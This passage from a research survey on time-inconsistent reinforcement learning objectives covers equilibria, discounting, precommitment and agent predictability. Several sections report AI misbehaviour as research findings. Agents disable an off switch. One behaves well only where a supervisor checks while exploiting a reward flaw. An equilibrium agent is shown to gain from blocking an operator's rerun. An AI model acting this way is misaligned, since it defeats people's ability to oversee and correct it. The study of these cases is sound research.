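Interest in such objectives grew after Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models trained with ordinary rewards beat their base models when each gives one answer, but lose to them when each gives many. Training had made good answers more likely on many problems but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. In the same year, Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 models with unbiased, lower-variance estimates of the pass-at-$k$ gradient. Larger $k$ let the models solve more and harder problems, including on tasks where ordinary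 training stalled. Starting with a large $k$ and reducing it during training improved both the single-answer success rate and pass-at-$k$.

Without such a schedule, improving one goal can worsen the other. For example, a hard prompt might have a success rate of 0.05 and an easy one 0.8. A change to the network that raises the first by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.03 reduces the average single-answer success rate by 0.01. But it raises average pass-at-8 by about 0.027, because the small loss on the easy prompt hardly affects the chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

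The conflict arises only because the prompts share one network. For a single prompt, pass-at-$k$ increases with the expected return, which is the success rate, so both rank policies in the same order. If the model could adjust its answers to each prompt independently, training for any $k$ would have the same optimum.

Randomness can also help when a model must behave the same way on different problems. Suppose a model can't tell two types of problem apart. Method A solves only the first type, which makes up 60% of cases, and method B solves only the second. With one attempt, the best policy is always to use A, which succeeds 60% of the time. With two independent attempts, choosing A with probability 0.6 each time, and B otherwise, raises the chance of at least one success from 0.6 to 0.76. As with Robbie and Bobbie, a mixture does better than either pure choice because the objective is concave.

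If the model answers each prompt in a single step, this goal, unlike the coin toss between Robbie and Bobbie, leaves no intermediate state at which the model could re-evaluate the objective and switch to a different plan. The nonlinearity changes which prompts get the most weight in training, but it does not make the model's behaviour inconsistent over time.

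## Whether an equilibrium exists and training finds it

Gradient-based learners optimize for the precommitted policy and behave like an equilibrium agent only by accident. A designer who wants an equilibrium because they expect later decision-makers to re-evaluate the plan needs a method that searches for one. The method's success depends on whether an equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, how much computation it takes to find, and whether learning converges to it. Learning can fail even when the equilibrium exists and is unique, as in one two-state problem where a standard algorithm never reaches it.

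### No last self to start from

When a problem has a last step and finitely many actions, backward induction always produces an equilibrium, because the last self can choose without predicting what later selves will do. If the problem goes on forever, there is no last self, so backward induction has nowhere to start.

Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, use a small example by Jaśkiewicz and Nowak to show what can go wrong. The agent counts today's reward in full and gives a reward $n$ steps away the weight $0.5 \times 0.8^n$, a form of impatience known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. In state 1 it can choose Move, which pays nothing and leads to state 2, or Take, which pays 2 but leads to state 2 only half of the time. State 2 pays 17 and leads back to state 1. The best choice in state 1 depends on what the later selves will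 do there:

| Later selves in state 1 | Move now | Take now |
|---|---|---|
| Always Move | 18.89 | 19.00 |
| Always Take | 16.86 | 16.71 |
| Toss a fair coin | 18.00 | 18.00 |

Let $D$ be the advantage of being in state 2 rather than state 1 at the next step, with later rewards discounted at 0.8 per step. Move raises the chance of reaching state 2 by one half, and the current self gives the next step a weight of 0.4, so Move gains $0.2D$ and gives up 2. It is the better choice when $D$ is above 10. If the later selves always move, the agent soon gets from state 1 to the next reward of 17, and $D$ is 9.44. If they always take, the agent may stay in state 1 longer, and $D$ rises to 10.71. In both cases, the current self does better by doing the opposite. If the later selves choose by a fair coin toss, $D$ is exactly 10 and the current self is indifferent, so the coin toss is an equilibrium.

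An equilibrium without randomisation does exist if the rule may depend on the time step. If the problem has a last step, the last self takes the 2, the self before it moves, the one before that takes, and so on back to the start. The first action therefore depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. If there is no last step, moving on even steps and taking on odd steps is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Counting the coin toss, the problem then has at least three equilibria.

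A designer who wants one rule for all dates may therefore have to accept randomisation, which a standard problem never requires.

### Adding a reward for randomness and shrinking it

*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a randomised equilibrium exists for general non-exponential discounting when there are finitely many states. The proof first adds a bonus for randomness, equal to $\lambda$ times the entropy of the agent's choice. For finitely many actions with probabilities $p_a$, the entropy is $-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely.

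With the bonus, the current self has exactly one best response to the later selves. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of an action without the current bonus, the best probabilities are

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}}.$$

These probabilities change smoothly with the values, whereas the best single action changes abruptly when two actions tie. This smoothness lets us use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself has a fixed point, a point that it maps to itself. Here the map takes the later selves' values, computes the best response, and returns the values that result if every self adopts that response. A fixed point of this map is an equilibrium of the problem with the bonus.

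Bayraktar and colleagues then let $\lambda$ shrink to zero and show that some sequence of the corresponding equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original problem. In the example with Move and Take, the equilibrium probability of Move is about 0.49 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and approaches one half as the bonus disappears.

Two papers extend the method. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, allow an infinite list of states, unbounded rewards, and rewards that depend on the time and state from which the agent evaluates them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency*, treat continuous time with no end date. They note that learning algorithms often add an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, and that the convergence result supports using a small one when the target is a true equilibrium.

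That support is limited, because Wang and colleagues assume that the agent controls only the average direction in which the state moves, not how much it fluctuates. An investor who buys more of a risky asset changes both. Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, warn that a small bonus may not give a good approximation in such problems. The three existence theorems also cover only expected sums of rewards with unusual discounting or a changing point of view, not nonlinear functions of an expected return. They therefore leave open whether an equilibrium exists for mean minus variance or Nash welfare when there is no last step.

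### How long the computation can take

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent whose discount factor changes over time. With a factor of 0.95, the agent at step 0 prefers a reward of 110 at step 4 to a reward of 100 at step 3. If the factor drops to 0.75 at step 1, the agent then prefers the 100.

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2014 that an equilibrium always exists in this setting, by considering longer and longer finite versions of the problem, but their proof gives no procedure for finding one. Gan and colleagues provide a procedure for discount factors that approach a limit, as long as no two genuinely different policies tie for best at that limit. From some date $T$ onwards, every self has the same optimal policy, so all of them following it is an equilibrium. Backward induction can therefore start at $T$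 and determine the earlier actions.

But $T$ may be very late. Gan and colleagues prove that it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether some equilibrium begins with a given action, even if the discount factor is constant up to $T$ and zero afterwards. Every algorithm for this problem therefore needs exponential time on some inputs, whether or not P equals NP. The NP-hardness of the mean-variance problem rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if P differs from NP, which is unproven.

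The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because "exponential" is relative to the length of the problem's description. A date of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write down, but backward induction has to go through a million steps. If the length of the description grows in proportion to $T$, the hardness disappears. The proof starts from an ordinary problem with a constant discount factor and a fixed number of steps, where finding the best first action is already this hard, so the difficulty doesn't come from the disagreement between selves. Changing the discount factor once makes an otherwise easy infinite-horizon problem as hard as one with a distant deadline.

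Gan and colleagues also consider approximate equilibria, in which no self can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by changing its action. These exist even when policies tie at the limit. The time to compute one depends mainly on how soon the discount factor gets close to its limit.

### One equilibrium and a cycle around it

Cao and Wang's counterexample is small enough to solve completely, yet policy iteration fails on it. The agent starts in a bad state and chooses a probability $a$ of leaving, anywhere from 0 to 1. It receives $-2-4a$ for that step. Once it has left, it receives 0 forever. A reward $k$ steps away has the weight

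$$\tfrac12(0.99)^k + \tfrac12(0.01)^k.$$

The next step counts half as much as the present one, and each step after that counts only 1 or 2% less than the one before it. The entropy weight is $\lambda = 0.01$.

Let $x$ be the current self's value for being in the bad state at the next step, with the discount already applied. Apart from the small entropy bonus, its score is

$$-2 - 4a + (1-a)\,x = (x-2) - (x+4)\,a.$$

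It should leave if $x$ is below −4 and stay if $x$ is above −4.

If we ignore the bonus for now, the current self prefers to stay when the later selves' policy is to leave at the first opportunity, and to leave when their policy is to stay forever. In the first case, the next self receives −6 for leaving, which the current self counts as −3. Staying now is then worth $-2-3=-5$, which is better than the −6 for leaving now. In the second case, the later selves' rewards of −2 per step add up to about −99 for the current self, which is far worse than the −6 for leaving now.

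Policy iteration switches every self at once to the best response to the current policy, so it swings between extremes. Starting from $x=0$, the estimates are −81.7, −3.04 and −50.6, then alternate between about −3.04 and −50.7. (The entropy bonus makes a self that prefers to stay leave about 1% of the time, which keeps the lower value above −99.) Stopping training after one round produces an agent that leaves almost immediately, and stopping a round later produces one that typically stays about a hundred steps.

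The only equilibrium of the problem with the bonus lies between these extremes, at $x \approx -3.998$. Leaving and staying are nearly tied there, and the agent leaves with an average probability of about 0.49 per step. Policy iteration moves away from this point even if it starts very close, because the slope of the update there is about −33. An estimate that is off by 0.001 is off by about 0.033 in the opposite direction one round later.

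Smaller steps would stop the cycle in this example. If each round moved the estimate only 2% of the way to its new value, an error near the equilibrium would shrink to about a third of its size every round. The cycle occurs because all the selves move too far at once, so more accurate estimates would not remove it.

### When policy iteration does converge

Cao and Wang prove that the same algorithm converges when discounting is strong enough. Their theorem covers discount functions that are mixtures of exponentials, none of which has a factor above some $\rho_0$. The error shrinks in each round by at least the factor

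$$\theta = \frac{\rho_0\, C_1}{\lambda\,(1-\rho_0\, C_0)},$$

provided that $\rho_0 C_0$ and $\theta$ are both below 1. The constants $C_0$ and $C_1$ depend on the rewards and transitions. Under these conditions there is also only one equilibrium of the problem with the bonus. With strong discounting, a change in the later selves' behaviour has little effect on the current self's values, so its response changes little too.

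The theorem also exposes a conflict over the entropy weight. Cao and Wang bound how much a self could still gain by deviating in the original problem, which has no bonus. After $n$ rounds the bound is proportional to

$$\lambda\,(1+|\ln\lambda|) + \theta^{\,n-1} \times (\text{initial error}).$$

The first term measures the distortion that the bonus causes, and a smaller $\lambda$ reduces it. But $\theta$ contains $1/\lambda$, so a smaller $\lambda$ also makes the second term shrink more slowly over the rounds, and below some $\lambda$ the guarantee no longer applies. More rounds can't remove the distortion at a given $\lambda$, so for a given discount function, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training gets arbitrarily close to a true equilibrium.

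The Move and Take example shows the same conflict. Near the equilibrium, one round of policy iteration multiplies the error in the probability of Move by about $-1/(16\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this factor is about −0.6, so the error shrinks toward zero. At $\lambda = 0.01$ it is about −6, and the policy ends up switching between almost always moving and almost always taking. The change from shrinking to growing errors happens near $\lambda = 0.06$. The existence proof can let the bonus shrink to zero because it doesn't require an algorithm to find the equilibrium.

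Cao and Wang demonstrate convergence on a problem with six states, a discount function that mixes powers of 0.85 and 0.10, and $\lambda = 2.5$. The bonus is much larger than in the counterexample, and future rewards are discounted more heavily. The change between rounds falls roughly exponentially.

For continuous-time problems with a fixed end date, Huang and colleagues prove convergence without requiring strong discounting. They show that, with an entropy bonus, policy iteration approaches a unique equilibrium exponentially fast. Since values need not rise from round to round and there is no known optimum, they show that successive rounds differ by less and less, which forces the policies to converge, and then verify that the limit is an equilibrium. An earlier proof for mean-variance investing, by Dai and co-authors, required the starting policy to be close to the equilibrium. The new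 proof works from any sufficiently smooth starting policy, but again assumes that the agent's actions affect only the average direction of movement.

With a finite horizon, choices can be determined backwards from the last step, as in discrete time, which removes the circular dependence that causes the cycle. With an infinite horizon, every self responds to other selves that are also about to change their choices.

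### Learning an equilibrium from experience

All of these convergence results assume a known model. For agents that must learn from experience, the evidence is mostly from small experiments. Lesmana and colleagues tested backward Q-learning in two grid worlds, which can reveal how it differs from other approximate forms of policy iteration but provide little evidence about large problems.

The method of Eshwar and colleagues, also for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, builds in the smaller steps that policy iteration lacks. It keeps an estimate $W(s,a)$ of each action's value to the self that takes it. After a reward $r$, the agent observes the next reward $r'$ and the next self's estimate $W'$, and moves $W(s,a)$ slightly towards

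$$r + \gamma W' - (1-\sigma)\gamma\, r',$$

where $\sigma$ is the extra discount on everything after today. The last term is a correction. The next self counts $r'$ in full, but the current self counts only a fraction $\sigma$ of it. Meanwhile the policy shifts towards actions with above-average estimates. The policy adapts quickly and the estimates change slowly, so the estimates never jump to the values of a completely different policy. In the example with Move and Take, Eshwar and colleagues show that the idealised version of these updates reaches the coin toss: wherever Move looks better, the estimates drift towards the region where Take looks better, and vice versa, until they settle on the boundary.

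They prove that if the learning process converges, it has found an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it converges. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium it finds, and their inventory experiment shows that this matters.

A car dealer in the experiment has room for two cars, buys them for \$500, sells them for \$900 and pays \$50 a day for each unsold one. Demand is 0, 1 or 2 cars with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The dealer is very impatient ($\sigma = 0.3$, $\gamma = 0.9$). Repeated runs found three different equilibria, all of which sometimes randomise. Eshwar and colleagues also trained a gradient-based learner on the score from the start, and calculated what a naive dealer would do who keeps deviating from that learner's policy. From an empty showroom, the policies are worth:

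| Policy | Value to the current self |
|---|---|
| Always fill up to two cars (gradient-based) | 1,228 |
| Best equilibrium found | 1,064 |
| Second equilibrium | 1,053 |
| Third equilibrium | 1,040.5 |
| Naive: stock only one car | 830.5 |

Filling up to two cars isn't an equilibrium, because a dealer who expects to do so from tomorrow on can get 1,235.5 by buying only one car today. Stocking one car isn't an equilibrium either, because a dealer who expects to keep doing so would rather buy two today and get 839.6. As in the other examples, each simple rule makes a different action attractive, and the equilibria mix the two.

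The example also illustrates Zhang's objection that an equilibrium can be bad for all the selves. At every stock level, the current self would be better off if every self always filled up to two than under any of the three equilibria. But dealers who reconsider every morning would end up following the naive policy instead, which is much worse. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (2025) develops methods for learning the precommitted policy under the same kind of discounting. Bayraktar and colleagues, by contrast, criticise earlier learning algorithms for non-exponential discounting because later selves would abandon the policies these algorithms compute. This criticism assumes that later selves are free to do so.

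Guo and colleagues use neural networks and deterministic policies, partly because a randomised policy in continuous time is hard to sample from. Their method alternates between two tasks. For a fixed prediction of future outcomes, it turns the game between selves into an ordinary problem with a modified reward, and improves the policy with a gradient method. It then updates the prediction to match the new policy. For an investor who maximises the mean minus $\gamma/2$ times the variance (here $\gamma$ is risk aversion), the modified reward at time $t$ is

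$$-\tfrac12\,\gamma\,v^2 a^2\, e^{2r(T-t)},$$

where $a$ is the amount in the risky asset, $v$ its volatility and $r$ the interest rate. The investor thus pays at each moment for the variance that the current holding adds to final wealth, and otherwise maximises average wealth.

After 10,000 simulated episodes, the learned holding closely matched the known equilibrium. The method was also more accurate and less sensitive to its settings than a version of Q-learning with an entropy bonus. But Guo and colleagues gave the policy and value functions the exact mathematical form of the solution, so training only had to find a few numbers. Their convergence proof covers the updating of the prediction for a fixed policy, not the alternation between the two tasks, and it is in such an alternation that Cao and Wang's cycle arises. (Guo and colleagues do average successive versions of some networks,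 which damps the updates.)

Their second test is a fund that tries to track a market index. With a discount function that mixes two exponentials with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the learned policies and values varied much more between independent runs than with a single exponential. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the extra predictions that an equilibrium requires. But they trained the single-exponential version with a simpler algorithm that makes no such predictions, so the comparison can't show whether the problem itself is harder or the method is harder to train.

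## How predictable and stable each kind of agent is

Repeated training runs can produce different policies, but an agent can also be hard to predict in other ways. It may not carry out its plan, and it may act differently if it restarts partway through a task. To predict its next action, an observer has to know how much of its past matters. The agent may also have a reason to restrict its own later choices, or to undo restrictions it set earlier.

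The last column of the table is for an agent with a time-consistent objective, such as an average return, an expected utility of returns or a nested risk measure.

| Test | Precommitted | Naive | Equilibrium | Consistent objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it carry out its plan? | Yes, if nobody makes it re-plan | No, each new plan can replace the last | Yes, the plan allows for what later selves will do | Yes, a new plan agrees with the old one |
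| Does it act the same after a restart partway through? | Only if it keeps the numbers it chose at the start | Yes, it starts afresh at every step anyway | Yes, if it returns to the same equilibrium | Yes, if it keeps any running total it needs |
| Must an observer know its past? | Usually, because the plan depends on rewards so far or on branches not taken | No, the state and the time left are enough | Not if the policy comes from the backward recursion | Only if the objective needs a running total |
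| Can small errors change its behaviour sharply? | Yes, near a limit or between two local optima | Yes, whenever it makes a new plan | Yes, a near-tie for one self can change an earlier self's action | Actions can switch, but small errors cost little |
| Does retraining give the same policy? | With a variance penalty, it can depend on the starting point | Yes, if it solves each new problem exactly and no actions tie | Not always, as there may be several equilibria and training can cycle | Yes, if training finds the optimum and no actions tie |
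| Does it gain by restricting later choices or escaping earlier ones? | It gains nothing by restricting them, but a later re-evaluation favours escape | It would gain by restricting them but doesn't know it, and it escapes freely | Yes, and its later selves gain by escaping | No |

The naive agent misjudges its own behaviour, but an observer can predict every action by working out the best plan afresh from each state. In the portfolio problem, the naive investor's holding depends only on the time left. The precommitted investor follows its original plan, but an observer who arrives partway through needs to know its starting wealth as well as its current wealth to work out its holding.

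Predictability alone is worth little, though. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent chooses a rate at every moment until time $T$, and the self at time $t$ wants the rate at each later time $s$ to be close to $2(s-t)$. The best rate for the present moment is zero, so the naive agent always chooses zero. Choosing the rate $T-t$ at each time $t$ would make the loss one sixth lower, as judged from every moment before $T$.

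Small errors can change any agent's choice between two nearly equal actions. With a consistent objective, this does little harm because every self assigns the actions the same values. With a time-inconsistent objective, two actions can be nearly equal for one self and far apart for another. Suppose action $b$ in the Safe/Enter problem gave an even chance of 2.5 or 3.5 instead of a certain 3. At $y$, both actions would then score 2. From the start, however, "Enter, then $b$" would score 1 and "Enter, then $a$" would score 2.

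A tiny error in favour of $b$ could therefore make the naive agent lose a full point by the starting self's standard. An equilibrium agent with the same error would change its first action from Enter to Safe. The precommitted agent compares whole plans from the start, and the gap between them is too wide for a small error to matter. Errors matter more to it near a limit, where noisy estimates can make a plan that breaks the limit look acceptable.

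### Plans that survive re-evaluation

Lesmana and Pun favour equilibrium plans mainly because these plans survive re-evaluation. They give the example of an agent that keeps learning while it acts on a person's behalf. The environment may differ from what the agent expected at the start, especially over a long task, so the agent should be open to reconsidering its plan. If it does reconsider, it may abandon a precommitted plan.

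An equilibrium plan offers narrower protection than the example suggests. Lesmana and Pun explain in a footnote that they call equilibrium plans robust only to the inconsistency in the agent's own objective, which the agent can know about in advance, and not to surprises from the environment. If an agent discovers an error in its model, its old plan may no longer be an equilibrium, and it then has to compute a new one. A precommitted agent can also correct its model.

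An agent will also keep to a precommitted plan when it re-evaluates if it keeps the numbers it chose at the start, such as its guess at the average return. Zhang mentions research that modifies the later selves' objective to make the precommitted plan consistent. In Zhang's view, whether a later self should use the modified objective or the original one depends on the agent's preferences. With a machine, the designer can decide, but the plan then depends on keeping the stored guess through every software update and handover to a new operator.

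Equilibrium agents may also need a memory. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that counts the rewards of the current step and the next one in full and ignores everything later. At step $t$ it can either wait or collect a reward of $t/(t+1)$, after which it gets no more rewards. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. If the agent is naive, it plans at every step to wait and collect the larger reward at the next step, so it never collects anything.

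The game between the agent's selves has exactly two equilibria, because each self prefers to wait if it expects the next one to collect, and to collect otherwise. The agent therefore collects either at odd steps, which gives it 1/2 immediately, or at even steps, which gives it 2/3 one step later. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the first self should choose the equilibrium that gives 2/3. But every later self is in the same position, so an agent that recalculated the equilibria at each step and chose the one it preferred would wait forever, like the naive agent. To avoid this, the agent has to remember which equilibrium it is playing.

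Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity another reason to use consistent discounting. They also prove that slight inconsistency does little harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first self's loss from constant re-optimising is at most the total difference between the weights that successive selves give to the same future rewards. For example, an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ that looks only 100 steps ahead loses at most about 0.12, out of a maximum of about 19. The loss can be large for the agent that waits forever because its weights change abruptly. It ignores a reward two steps away, then counts it in full one step later. Game-playing programs also often search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter note that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games keep offering a better reward for waiting.

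### What it is worth to lose an option

An agent that foresees its later choices may want to prevent some of them. Lattimore and Hutter compare it to a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning, knowing they will be tempted that evening.

In the Safe/Enter problem, the equilibrium agent takes Safe, for a score of 1.8, because its later self would take $b$ after entering. If it could remove $b$ at the start, it would enter and get 2 for certain, so it would give up any fixed amount of reward below 0.2 to do so. With a general weight $\lambda$ on variance, the value of removing $b$ is 0 for $\lambda$ up to 2, $0.25\lambda - 0.5$ for $\lambda$ between 2 and 2.8, and 0.2 for larger $\lambda$.

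The naive agent would benefit more, since its score from the start would rise from 1.5 to 2. But it wouldn't pay for the restriction, because it already expects to take $a$. The precommitted agent wouldn't benefit from the restriction, because it will take $a$ anyway. For an agent with a consistent objective, removing an option can never raise the score.

At $y$ the later self has an incentive to undo the restriction, because getting $b$ back would raise its score from 2 to 3. It would give up as much as 1 point of score to do so, while the starting self would give up at most 0.2 to have the restriction in place. A restriction is therefore useless if the later self can undo it with little loss of score.

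It doesn't matter to the starting self who would choose $b$. If an operator intended to rerun the planning software at $y$, the agent would gain the same 0.2 by preventing the rerun. An equilibrium agent can therefore have a motive to interfere with other people's later decisions, even though its objective depends only on the mean and variance of its return.

### A learner that chooses to bind itself

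An agent can acquire this motive without reasoning about its later selves. In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) built a learner that acquires it from experience. The learner chooses between a reward of 10 after one step and a reward of 50 after 50 steps. One hundred steps before that choice, it can give up the smaller reward, leaving only the larger one.

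The learner discounts approximately hyperbolically, giving a reward $d$ steps away the weight $1/(1+d)$. Just before the choice, the small reward is worth 5 and the large one 0.98. 100 steps earlier, the small reward is worth 0.10 and the large one 0.33. After training, the learner chose the small reward 5.2 times as often as the large one when it had the choice, but it gave up that choice in advance 2.3 times as often as it kept the choice open.

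Kurth-Nelson and Redish's learner acts on the average of the values held by 1,000 simple learners, each with its own constant discount factor. This averaging produces the hyperbolic weights. None of the simple learners would bind itself, because each one that prefers the small reward also prefers to keep the choice open. The combined learner can still bind itself, because the value of keeping the choice open comes mostly from the most impatient learners, and the long delay removes most of their contribution. More of the large reward's value remains because it comes mostly from the patient learners.

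Three other models of hyperbolic discounting never learned to commit to the large reward by giving up the choice in advance. They store a single value for each state. If the small reward is worth more when the choice arrives, the state that offers the choice has a higher value than the state that offers only the large reward. Discounting both values over the same delay doesn't change their order, so the learner keeps the choice open.

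The preference for binding is also sensitive to the agent's design. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish used 100 simple learners instead of 1,000, the preference disappeared, although the average discount curve was almost the same. Raising the largest discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 restored the preference. A longer delay before the choice also made the learner more likely to bind itself, which matches Rachlin and Green's 1972 experiment with pigeons.

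### How training decides the response to overrides

An external restriction affects an agent's earlier choices only if the agent takes it into account. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether the agent does so depends on the training algorithm. They extend the usual decision process so that the action carried out can differ from the one the policy chose, for example when a supervisor overrides the policy.

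Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, even if a supervisor would prevent that action. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without any overrides, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa, a related algorithm, values the next state by a single next action. "Virtual" Sarsa uses an action drawn from the policy, so it also ignores overrides. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action actually carried out, so it accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action. In some problems, empirical Sarsa has no solution to converge to. Evolution strategies, which try variations of the whole policy and keep those that earn more, account for all overrides.

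Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in three small environments. In the first, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but ends up in the other one 10% of the time. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either case. If the agent is in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3. In the second environment, the agent can disable an off switch that might stop it from reaching its goal. In the third, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random.

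| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

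The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the first environment, where an agent that always chose reality and completed the task would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because these algorithms make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

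No algorithm behaved as desired in both of the other environments. An agent that allows for changes to its actions avoids the whisky but also disables the off switch. A designer can avoid this conflict by treating drunkenness as part of the environment rather than as an override, and Q-learning would then avoid the whisky.

In the first environment, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. In the off-switch environment, individual runs of virtual Sarsa moved back and forth between strategies, probably because the learning rate was constant.

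These environments have ordinary rewards, but the same difference between algorithms could matter for a time-inconsistent objective. Suppose an operator replaces $b$ with $a$ in nearly every episode of the Safe/Enter problem. A learner that records the actions carried out would find that entering almost always returns 2, and would enter. A learner that assumes it will get its preferred action at $y$ would still expect $b$ and take Safe, so the restriction would bring no benefit from the start.

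### Inferring what an inconsistent agent wants

An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour may misread its goals. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied this with simulated people looking for lunch in a town. Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop, but they discount hyperbolically, so donuts tempt them when they are nearby. Alice is naive, so she takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a donut shop, and gives in. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

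In Evans and colleagues' model, Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict their own later choices. Both weight a reward at delay $d$ by $1/(1+kd)$. Alice assumes that $d$ steps from now she will still measure delays from today, whereas Beth knows that she will measure them from that later time. An observer can infer an agent's preferences, discount rate and type by calculating how likely each candidate combination makes the observed route.

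The observer watches one agent over three lunches. The agent eats donuts twice and takes the long route to the café once. An observer who assumes the agent is consistent concludes that it prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as a random mistake. This observer also predicts later choices poorly, because it expects more such mistakes. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and a higher probability if the observer thinks random mistakes are less likely.

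Human judges drew similar conclusions, but the evidence is weak. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so an even split is possible. Another experiment gives stronger support. Its 120 participants already knew that the agent usually went to the café, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. People who didn't know this often thought of other reasons, such as that Beth was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

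An observer can misread an agent with a variance penalty in the same way. In the Safe/Enter problem, the naive agent enters and takes $b$, as an agent with $\lambda$ below 2 would, so an observer who assumes consistency would conclude that it gives variance little weight. The equilibrium agent chooses Safe, which the observer could explain only as a mistake, because "Enter, then $a$" gives a certain 2 and is better than Safe for every $\lambda$.

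An observer that knows which type of agent it is watching may still be unable to learn enough about the agent's reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers precommitted, naive and equilibrium agents that choose better options more often, but not always. It proves that, for each type, even unlimited observations do not in general determine the reward precisely enough to work out the right policy under a different kind of discounting. An assistant that learned Alice's preferences from her lunches might therefore be unable to plan for her as she would want if she weren't tempted.

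### Tests on trained agents

Few experiments apply these tests to trained agents. *Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) simulated a planning agent with several kinds of discounting and found that it behaved as the theory predicts, but the agent already knew its environment, so it had nothing to learn. Recent experiments are mostly on language models and concern impatience rather than variance, cost limits or fairness.

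*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports cases in which the written reasoning of Qwen3 models contradicts their answer. Offered \$14 today or \$280 in 19 days, a small model wrote that it preferred \$14 today and then answered "later". In another case, it chose \$47 today over \$924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was \$925. Any agent that compares two rewards has to switch at some amount, but the model gave nearly the same reasons for taking the \$47 both times. An observer who relied on the written plan would have predicted the wrong choice at \$925.

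A language model's time preferences can also depend on the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model's choices change between prompts that emphasise the future and prompts that emphasise the present. Models built for reasoning chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future. If the wording changes partway through a task, a model like this may abandon its plan even if its preferences are consistent under any one prompt.

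*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) sets a task that comes closer to re-evaluation. Over 20 steps, an agent can claim a reward of 1 at any time, which ends the episode, or wait until the end for a reward of 2. This can reveal an unstable agent, but not the kind of inconsistency that Strotz described, because the larger reward gets closer with every step while the smaller one is always available immediately. An agent that is willing to wait at the first step should therefore be even more willing later, whether it discounts exponentially or hyperbolically. If it waits for ten steps and then claims the smaller reward, something other than discounting has changed its choice. A test for preference reversals would need both rewards to get closer over time, as in the choice between one apple and two.

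*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences together with its discounting, limited planning, tendency to repeat earlier actions and occasional random choices. An observer who ignored these other factors might mistake any of them for a preference, as in the donut example.

Researchers can sometimes read a plan from an agent's network when the agent doesn't write its plans down. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to decode an agent's planned actions. The decoded plan became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute at the start of an episode. The same method could identify a naive agent in the Safe/Enter problem, because the plan decoded at the start would contain $a$ but the agent would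 then take $b$.
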